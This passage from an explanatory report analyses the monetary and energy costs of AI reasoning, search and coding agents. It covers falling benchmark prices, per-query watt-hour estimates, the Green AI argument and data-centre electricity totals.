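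The cost can't be calculated from the number of agents and hours without token counts. As a rough illustration, 10,000 agents each writing 50 tokens a second for 88 hours would produce about 160 billion tokens, which would cost about $8 million at GPT-6 Astra's output price. The true cost could be much lower, because agents spend time waiting for tools, or higher, because they also read a lot of input. The 88 hours may also leave out earlier human work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished research, which OpenAI denies having seen.

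Anthropic reported in "Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude" (July 2026) that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. This took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

Such figures describe successes, and the average cost of a success depends on how many attempts fail. If an attempt costs $100,000 and one in ten succeeds, each success costs $1 million on average. Failed attempts can also use more resources than successful ones, as Fan and colleagues found for coding agents in a 2025 study cited by Sun and colleagues. The published cost of a single success is therefore a lower limit on the expected cost of the next one, unless the developer also reports the failures or has learned something that makes the next problem easier.

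More reasoning also does little to fix some weaknesses. On *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did on text.

### The falling price of a given score

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. Epoch AI, where they work, found the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The price fell by an average of 47% per quarter, which leaves about 8% of the original price after a year.

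| Measured over | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 47% | 13-fold |
| Game-based puzzles | 39% to 43% | 7- to 10-fold |
| Mathematics | 50% to 52% | 16- to 19-fold |
| Any score, when a model first reaches it | 66% | 75-fold |
| Any score, two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold |

Epoch AI's best-known example of falling costs comes from GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, an o3 model could score 75% for about $0.30 per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question. That is about an 80-fold fall per year, so the example reflects the early, fast phase of the decline rather than the average.

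The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers the period since 2023, and Epoch AI relies on coarser evidence for earlier years. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs fell unevenly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

Other estimates are lower, and they depend on the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a five- to tenfold fall per year. It cites a study by Erol and colleagues in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold per year on MATH-500 but only 3.2-fold on AIME 2024.

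*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. All of that fall came from new models that were more capable but sold at similar prices. The prices of existing models fell only 7% a year, and the overall index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

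The two results differ partly because Epoch AI follows the cheapest option for each score, while Zhu averages across all the models on sale. Epoch AI also measures the price of a whole answer, so its figure falls further when a newer model needs fewer tokens. Zhu's data did not establish a decline in the price of a completed task, but they are too limited to test Epoch AI's estimate, because the token counts come from a single measurement in mid-2026 and cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest prices.

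If Epoch AI's numbers are right, Ord was too pessimistic about how soon o3's results would become affordable. Ord assumed that costs would fall about fourfold a year, which would close a thousandfold gap with human workers in five years. At Epoch AI's rate of 13-fold a year, closing it would take about 2.7 years.

The price of a result can fall by more than the computation it requires. Ord's fourfold figure combines two of Epoch AI's earlier estimates, that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year and that compute gets about 1.4 times cheaper. A 13-fold fall in price is about three times what these two trends explain. Faster progress on small models could account for some of the difference, and competition probably accounts for some too. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance before rivals catch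 up.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that the price per token of reasoning models fell from 83 times that of ordinary models to about half of it within two quarters, largely because of competition from DeepSeek-R1. The arithmetic needed per token is very unlikely to have changed that much in six months.

Total computation can also rise while each answer gets cheaper, because people ask more questions and harder ones. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at close to $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. That spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. If compute gets 1.4 times cheaper each year, Anthropic's spending buys more than five times as much compute each year as the year before. That includes compute for training as well as for answering questions,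 but cheaper answers clearly have not reduced total computation or the energy it uses.

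## How much energy does this use, and what does the Green AI argument show?

A typical chatbot answer uses less than one watt-hour of electricity. One watt-hour would run a 100-watt television for 36 seconds. A long chain of reasoning uses from about half a watt-hour to ten or more, depending on the model, and a coding agent can use over 100 watt-hours to carry out one instruction. The electricity for a single question is cheap, but search can multiply the total a popular service uses. The Green AI argument, first made in 2019, is that researchers should report the computation they use and treat efficiency as an achievement in itself.

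### From tokens to watt-hours

The energy for an answer depends on how much power a server draws and how many tokens it writes in that time. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, estimate the watt-hours for one query as

E = PUE × P × L / (3.6 × S)

where P is the server's power in kilowatts, L is the number of output tokens, and S is the number of tokens per second that the server writes for all its users together. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the data centre's total electricity divided by the amount its computers use, so it accounts for cooling and power losses. Dividing by 3.6 converts kilojoules to watt-hours. If a server draws 7 kilowatts and writes 2,000 tokens a second in a data centre with a PUE of 1.2, a 300-token answer takes 0.35 watt-hours.

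S depends heavily on batch size, the number of requests a chip works on at once. A chip draws considerable power even when it is mostly idle, so small batches waste much of it. Chung, Wu and colleagues found in *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) that larger batches can cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five.

Long reasoning makes large batches harder to achieve. Each chain's KV cache takes up memory on the chip, so fewer long chains fit at once. Chung and colleagues measured this with Qwen 3 32B, a model that can answer with or without reasoning, on one Nvidia B200 chip:

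| | Conversation, no reasoning | Problem solving, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| Output tokens per answer | 627 | 7,035 |
| Energy per token | 0.151 joules | 0.312 joules |
| Energy per answer | 95 joules (0.03 Wh) | 2,192 joules (0.61 Wh) |

The reasoning answers were 11 times as long and used twice as much energy per token, so each took 23 times as much energy. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes*, found that energy per token also rises within a long answer. The last tokens of very long outputs each took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as the first 8,000 did.

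*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that turning reasoning on changed the energy per token by less than 0.4%. The energy per problem rose only because the model wrote more, by 75% on AIME and 21% on MATH-500. But the chips in the study used about 17.5 joules per token, more than 50 times the figure for Qwen 3 32B. The model and hardware may explain much of that gap. The chips may also have handled few requests at a time, in which case long chains would not have raised the energy per token by displacing other requests.

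### Google's 0.24 watt-hours

The best-documented energy figure from a large service comes from Google. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. They measured the energy used by the machines that serve the app and divided it by the number of prompts.

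| Part of the system | Energy per median prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 Wh |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 Wh |
| Idle machines held in reserve | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 Wh |

The total is about 1.7 times the energy used by the chips alone. Most published benchmarks measure only the chips' energy and keep the chips busy. When Google measured energy the same way, using its most efficient data centres, its estimate fell to 0.10 watt-hours.

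The 0.24 figure also gives little information about long reasoning. Google chose a median because a small share of prompts, including those with many tokens, uses a disproportionate amount of energy and would distort an average. To calculate the median, it ranked its models by average energy per prompt, then reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. A user who asks for a long chain of thought may use far more energy without changing the median.

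Other estimates differ widely, partly for the reasons above. Elsworth and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate of about 3 watt-hours for a ChatGPT prompt, which assumed older chips. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of 0.34 watt-hours in 2025 without explaining what the figure included. For one open model, Llama 3.1 70B, Oviedo and colleagues list measurements of 1.72 and 0.04 watt-hours per query. The first came from a test that ran one request at a time, and the second from a test that used large batches.

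Developers of closed models rarely publish how much energy their models use, so outsiders have to estimate it. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* matches each closed model to open models with similar performance and uses the open models' measured energy. It assumes a PUE of 1.45, while Google reports 1.09 for its own data centres. Using 1.45 instead of 1.09 would raise an estimate by about a third.

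Carbon estimates vary even more, because they also depend on where the electricity comes from. Google reports 0.03 grams of CO₂-equivalent per median prompt, including emissions from making the chips. Its calculation uses a rate of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, which is lower because Google gets credit for the clean power it buys. The grids that supply its data centres averaged 345 grams per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the electricity for a prompt would emit about 0.08 grams. The CLEER Dashboard assumes on-site gas generators by default, at 640 grams per kilowatt-hour.

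### What reasoning adds

Yang and Armour ran the most controlled comparison of energy use with and without reasoning. They tested open models that can work in both modes on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, science, coding, knowledge, tool use and following instructions. Across 44 comparisons using the same weights and hardware, turning reasoning on multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points. In eight of the 44, the score was lower with reasoning.

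The gain depended heavily on the model family. Nvidia's Nemotron models gained a median of 20.6 points, while Alibaba's Qwen models lost 0.7. But the Qwen models often reached the output limit before answering, so some of their losses came from the limit rather than poor reasoning. Raising the limit above 32,000 tokens added 7 to 25 points on AIME 2026 for four models and multiplied energy use by 1.1 to 6.1.

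The extra energy used per point gained in the last doubling of the limit varied greatly between models. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning used 1 extra watt-hour for each additional point on AIME, and GLM-5.3-Flash used 239. On coding problems, they used 5 and 1,869 watt-hours per point.

In all three size classes that Yang and Armour tested, a model without reasoning came within five points of the best score and used a quarter to a sixth of the energy. Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning used 27 times as much energy as Gemma-4-26B without reasoning but scored lower, 77.6 to 79.5. Choosing an efficient model can therefore save more energy than turning off reasoning in an inefficient one.

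In smaller tests too, reasoning consistently used more energy, but its benefit varied. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared reasoning models with ordinary models of similar size. The reasoning models used 14.3 times as much energy at about 4 billion parameters, 3.7 times at about 30 billion and 1.7 times at about 670 billion. Differences in training and design may account for some of these gaps. In *EdgeReasoning* (2025), which tested models on small devices, reasoning models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were over 7% more accurate than ordinary ones but used at least 20 times as much energy.

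Reasoning is hardest to justify on simple tasks. *SmartIntent* (2026) describes a system that turns requests into structured commands for controlling a building. On ordinary requests, reasoning raised the share of valid commands from the system's main model by 0.8 percentage points and energy use by 152%. On harder requests, the increases were 1.6 points and 79%. A Qwen model of similar size did worse with reasoning turned on, and its share of valid commands fell by 19 to 28 points.

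### A small model that reasons, or a larger one that does not

Whether a larger model uses less energy than a small model with extra compute depends on the baseline. In *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2025) tested Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. By default, the models answered with a single letter. The small model could also write a chain of thought of up to 512 tokens, or vote over up to 16 answers. Energy use is measured relative to the small model's direct answer.

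| Method | Mathematics, accuracy | Mathematics, energy | Computer science, accuracy | Computer science, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, direct answer | 11% | 1 | 38% | 1 |
| 1B, majority vote | 11% | 1.9 | 39% | 2.2 |
| 1B, chain of thought | 31% | 152 | 43% | 140 |
| 8B, direct answer | 39% | 1.4 | 56% | 1.4 |

Chain of thought multiplied the small model's energy use by roughly 120 to 150 in all eight subject areas. The larger model was more accurate in every area and used only 35% to 65% more energy than the small model did when answering directly. On mathematics, the small model with chain of thought used about 140 times as much energy per correct answer as the larger model.

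The factor is so large because the baseline is a one-letter answer, which takes one output token, while the chain can take hundreds. Wilhelm and colleagues also ran one request at a time, which wastes energy on every token and so wastes more on long outputs. The 11% accuracy is also odd, since guessing among four options would score 25%. The small model may often have failed to answer with a letter, in which case chain of thought may have fixed the format of its answers as well as the mathematics. The result is good evidence for using a larger model on short factual questions, but the factor of 150 should not be applied to reasoning in general.

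Jin, Wei and Brooks (2025), in *The Energy Cost of Reasoning*, found the opposite for mathematics. They compared Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. On MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 83.2% and used 135 watt-hours for the whole test. The 32-billion-parameter model without reasoning scored 45.7% and used 425 watt-hours.

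That baseline is weak, however. In Liu and colleagues' earlier comparison, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 76.8% on MATH with one ordinary chain of thought. Jin and colleagues apparently used plain models without the further training that helps a model follow instructions and work through problems, so part of the advantage they attribute to reasoning may come from that training.

The results for other tasks were less favourable to reasoning. On coding, moving from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters raised accuracy by 16.8 points and cut energy use by 40%, while adding reasoning to the smallest model gave a similar gain but used 57% more energy. On common-sense questions, the smallest model without reasoning beat the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models with reasoning. Reasoning increased energy use most on a set of short programming exercises, by a factor of 97. Taking a majority vote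 over five answers used 2.0 to 4.7 times as much energy as generating one answer and added little accuracy.

### One chain, 100 chains and a tree

The table estimates GPT-4's energy use on the Game of 24 from the earlier counts of about 67 output tokens for a chain of thought, 6,700 for 100 chains and 5,500 for Tree of Thoughts. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's energy use, so the estimates use Chung and colleagues' figures for Qwen 3 32B of 0.151 joules per token for short answers and 0.312 for long reasoning. The last column is the chip energy multiplied by 1.72, Google's ratio of total energy to chip energy.

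| Method | Output tokens | Chips only | Whole data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short chain | 67 | 0.003 Wh | 0.005 Wh |
| 100 short chains | 6,700 | 0.28 Wh | 0.48 Wh |
| Tree of Thoughts | 5,500 | 0.23 Wh | 0.40 Wh |
| One long reasoning chain | 7,035 | 0.61 Wh | 1.05 Wh |
| 100 long reasoning chains | 703,500 | 61 Wh | 105 Wh |

The table counts only output tokens, which makes the tree seem to use less energy than the 100 chains. The tree reads about 13,900 input tokens, compared with 2,200 for the chains. If an input token takes a fifth as much energy as an output token, as the prices suggest, the tree uses 0.60 watt-hours and the chains 0.52. The tree would still use less energy per solved puzzle, about 0.8 watt-hours compared with 1.05, because it solved 74% of the puzzles and the chains covered 49%.

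By default, a reasoning model now writes as much text as the older search methods, which used more than a single ordinary chain of thought. One long reasoning chain uses more energy than an entire search tree. Oviedo and colleagues estimate a median of 10.6 watt-hours for a long DeepSeek-R1 answer, so sampling 100 of them would use about a kilowatt-hour, and a larger model would use more.

OpenAI's o3 used 57 million tokens per task in its most expensive ARC-AGI test. If o3 used as much energy per token as Qwen 3 32B does when reasoning, each task would take about 8.5 kilowatt-hours, more than a quarter of what an average American home uses in a day. The real figure could be several times higher or lower, because o3's energy per token is unknown.

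### Agents

Agents use much more energy than chatbots because they make many calls and reread their history on each one. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts led to over 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of the tokens were earlier text that the model reread from its cache, and 0.4% were output.

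Hausfather's best estimate for the total was 170 kilowatt-hours, or about 150 watt-hours per prompt, more than 600 times Google's median. The token counts are exact, but the energy per token is an estimate. He assumed that rereading a cached token takes 10% as much energy as processing a new one, because Anthropic charges 10% as much for it. When he varied this assumption and tried other published methods, the totals ranged from 70 to 330 kilowatt-hours.

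Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, estimated the energy of Claude Code sessions in a similar way, deriving energy per token from estimates for a typical query and applying it to the token counts in the logs. Couch's median session came to about 41 watt-hours and Hausfather's to about 600, mostly because the two worked differently, with Couch's session using 592,000 tokens and Hausfather's roughly ten million. Per million tokens, the estimates are 69 and 60 watt-hours, but this agreement is only weak confirmation because neither Couch nor Hausfather had access to Anthropic's own measurements.

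Only part of this energy goes to search, because an agent that reads files and runs commands would use many tokens even if it considered only one solution. But agents also reason at length, retry after failures and sometimes run several copies in parallel, so sequential and parallel search now add up to the largest totals in agents.

### Red AI and Green AI

*Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) predates all of these systems. It was a response to a 300,000-fold increase in the compute used to train leading models between 2012 and 2018. The paper defines "Red AI" as research that improves accuracy through massive computation, and "Green AI" as research that produces new results without using more compute, and ideally while using less.

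"Green AI" raises concerns about the carbon emissions from so much computation and about access to research, since few students or academics can afford to compete when a good result takes hundreds of chips. It also argues that returns are shrinking, because a steady gain in accuracy tends to require an exponential increase in model size, data or experiments. Ord later made the same criticism of OpenAI's charts with logarithmic cost axes.

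To show how little attention efficiency received, "Green AI" examined a sample of 60 papers from three leading conferences. Depending on the conference, 75% to 90% of the sampled papers aimed to improve accuracy. At the two conferences devoted to experimental work, only 10% and 20% claimed an efficiency result.

Their equation for the cost of a research result R is

Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

where E is the cost of processing one example, D is the size of the training dataset, and H is the number of experiments used to choose the model's settings. Doubling any of the three doubles the cost. A team that trains on 1 billion examples and tries 50 settings pays for 50 billion passes through the model, even if it publishes only the best run.

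Schwartz and colleagues defined E to cover both training and use. One of their examples is AlphaGo, a Go program that used tree search and needed 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips to play a single game. But their other examples mostly concern training, and the equation has no term for the number of people who use the finished model. Adding one gives

lifetime cost ∝ E × D × H + k × E × Q

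where Q is the number of questions users ask and k is how much search multiplies the compute for each answer. (This ignores the extra arithmetic that training needs per token.) The first term is a one-time cost, while the second grows for as long as people use the model.

Suppose training and experiments take 10 gigawatt-hours and an ordinary answer takes 0.3 watt-hours. At 100 million questions a day, answering them would use as much energy as training and experiments after 333 days. If search multiplies the energy per answer by 10, it would take 33 days, and with 100 samples per question, just over three days. On these assumptions, the Green AI argument applies more strongly to search than to the systems its proponents had in mind.

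Search also raises the first term. A reasoning model writes many long chains during reinforcement learning, so its training includes a large amount of inference. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) measured this for Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning processed about 18.7 billion tokens for the reasoning version, 33 times as many as for the ordinary version. Writing the chains used 87% of the energy in the training steps specific to reasoning.

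The concern about access is weaker for search than for training, because researchers can test a search method on an existing model. Yao and colleagues estimated that their crossword experiments cost less than $100. That advantage disappears at the highest levels of compute, where running o3 on one ARC-AGI task cost thousands of dollars.

### What papers on search report

Schwartz and colleagues asked researchers to publish three things:

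- the total number of floating-point operations behind a result, including the experiments that did not make it into the paper;
- a "price tag", meaning the financial cost of developing, training and running the model;
- a curve of accuracy against budget, so that readers can see which method is best at the budget they can afford.

Papers on search do fairly well at reporting how accuracy changes with budget. Brown, Snell, Prucs and their colleagues all plotted or tabulated accuracy at many budgets, and comparisons at matched budgets have become common. Papers also often report prices, because many researchers rent their models and are billed for using them.

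Far fewer papers report operations or energy. *Chain-in-Tree* (2025), a paper on making tree search more efficient, reports tokens, calls and running time, and describes this as standard practice in the field. It omits floating-point operations, arguing that token counts track them closely for a fixed model. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) compares its method with Tree of Thoughts on tokens used and states explored. Miyamoto and colleagues count only output tokens. Wilhelm and colleagues write that most studies of inference-time methods don't report how much computation or energy the methods use. None of these papers surveys the search literature as the 60-paper survey did for 2019, so these examples show a pattern but not how common it is.

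*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* proposes that researchers state the unit they use to measure each method's resource use and report separately any resources that unit doesn't cover. For a tree search, they would then report the verifier's compute alongside the output tokens, which would settle several of the disputes over fair comparisons.

Token counts and parameter counts do not predict energy use well across models. In Yang and Armour's data, the model with fewer output tokens used more energy in 18% to 24% of pairs, and one model used 23 times as much energy as another with a nearly identical token count. Parameter counts were even less reliable. Token counts are adequate for comparing two search methods on the same model, the use that *Chain-in-Tree* defends, but not for comparing a small model that searches with a large one that does not.

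Schwartz and colleagues preferred counting floating-point operations to measuring electricity because electricity use depends on the hardware, making comparisons between laboratories unfair. They acknowledged that operation counts leave out memory use. That omission is serious for long chains of reasoning. Jin and colleagues found that chips generating long outputs spend much of their time waiting for memory, so operation counts understate the energy used.

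The objection to electricity as a measure in the 2019 *Green AI* paper has also weakened. Yang and Armour ran the same models on four hardware platforms and found that total energy varied by a factor of up to about four, but the ranking of the models was almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.99). A laboratory that publishes measured energy and names its hardware therefore gives others a usable comparison. A 2025 systematic review, also titled *Green AI*, found that many later definitions include energy, carbon and the whole life of a system, though researchers still cite the 2019 definition most.

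### Efficiency, value and small numbers

One reply to the Green AI argument is that efficiency is already improving quickly. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy for Google's median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Changes to the models accounted for a factor of 23, and fuller use of the machines for 1.4. Yang and Armour found that storing a model's parameters in a less precise number format saved about a quarter of the energy, with almost no change in scores. Oviedo and colleagues expect foreseeable improvements to cut energy per query by a factor of 8 to 20. The falling price of reaching a given benchmark score also suggests that efficiency is improving.

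These gains are real, but Google's figure is a median, which can fall because a company sends more prompts to small models, even if a hard question still uses as much energy as before. Anyone who cites the gains in reply to the Green AI argument also concedes much of it, since Schwartz and colleagues were asking for this kind of work and complained that research conferences did not reward it.

Another reply is that a correct answer may be worth far more than the energy used to produce it. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for 100 long chains costs about two cents. If they save an engineer an hour, that expense is trivial. Schwartz and colleagues did not dispute this. They presented Green AI as an option alongside Red AI and said both have contributions to make.

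But the reply justifies only the compute that changes the answer. Yang and Armour's range of 1 to 1,869 watt-hours per extra point, and the eight models that scored lower with reasoning, show how misleading the average benefit can be. A developer who turns on maximum effort for every request runs many reasoning chains that don't change the answer.

Prices correct this only weakly. Yang and Armour estimate that chips for one typical workload cost $24,000 to $34,000 to buy and $500 to $1,700 a year in electricity. A company that wants to save money will therefore try to keep its chips busy before it tries to cut power use. Busy chips also use less energy per token, so this often saves energy too. But when a company has spare capacity, extra samples cost it almost nothing and still use electricity.

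Another reply is that individual queries use little energy. Google's median prompt uses as much as nine seconds of television, so someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day would save more energy by watching less television. Even Hausfather, an unusually heavy user of agents, estimated that this use emits about 370 kilograms of CO₂-equivalent a year, or roughly 2% of an average American's emissions.

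The energy used by a typical query is a poor guide to total demand because a few long queries can dominate. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that serving a billion ordinary queries takes 0.7 gigawatt-hours. They estimate that if 10% of the queries are long, the total rises to 1.7 gigawatt-hours, which means the long queries use more than 60% of the energy. Efficiency improvements would cut the total to 0.8 gigawatt-hours, but only if the share of long queries stays at 10%.

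Emissions also depend on how the electricity is generated. Schwartz and colleagues decided against carbon as a measure partly because local electricity differs too much for researchers in different places to compare their results. Hausfather calculates that running the same work on mostly clean electricity would cut its emissions by about 90%, far more than careful prompting could. But many American data centres are being planned with their own power generation, and nearly three quarters of that capacity would burn natural gas.

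### The rebound argument and data-centre totals

The main counterargument to the point about efficiency is the rebound effect, in which people use more of something when it becomes cheaper to use. If use grows faster than efficiency, total consumption rises. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. If the energy per answer falls 33-fold, total energy use falls only if people request fewer than 33 times as many answers.

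Growth in demand can easily exceed such a gain, as the use of agents shows. Someone who replaces a chat prompt at 0.24 watt-hours with an agent prompt at 150 watt-hours uses over 600 times as much energy, far more than a 33-fold improvement can offset. Hausfather estimates that the same eight weeks of work would have used 950 kilowatt-hours on hardware from 2020, compared with 170 on current chips, but few people would have run that work at 2020 prices and speeds.

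People may be using more AI simply because it has become more capable, so rising energy use does not prove that efficiency gains caused a rebound. Measuring the rebound would require an estimate of how much people would have used AI at the old efficiency, which the evidence here does not include. The totals do show that efficiency gains so far have not been enough to reduce AI's electricity use.

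The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, a figure Yang and Armour cite, and about 485 in 2025 (Enlit World, "AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds", April 2026). The IEA now projects 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, "IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030", November 2026). Use would then grow by nearly 16% a year.

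Search accounts for an unknown part of this total. AI facilities also train models, generate images and video, and answer ordinary questions, and the rest of the electricity goes to data centres that do other work. Oviedo and colleagues' scenario of a billion queries a day, a tenth of them long, would use about 0.6 terawatt-hours a year, or just over 0.1% of the 2025 total. A billion agent prompts a day at Hausfather's 150 watt-hours each would use about 55 terawatt-hours a year, or 11%. Hausfather's use is far heavier than most people's, so the second figure illustrates scale and is not a forecast. The two figures differ almost entirely because of how much computation each request sets off.
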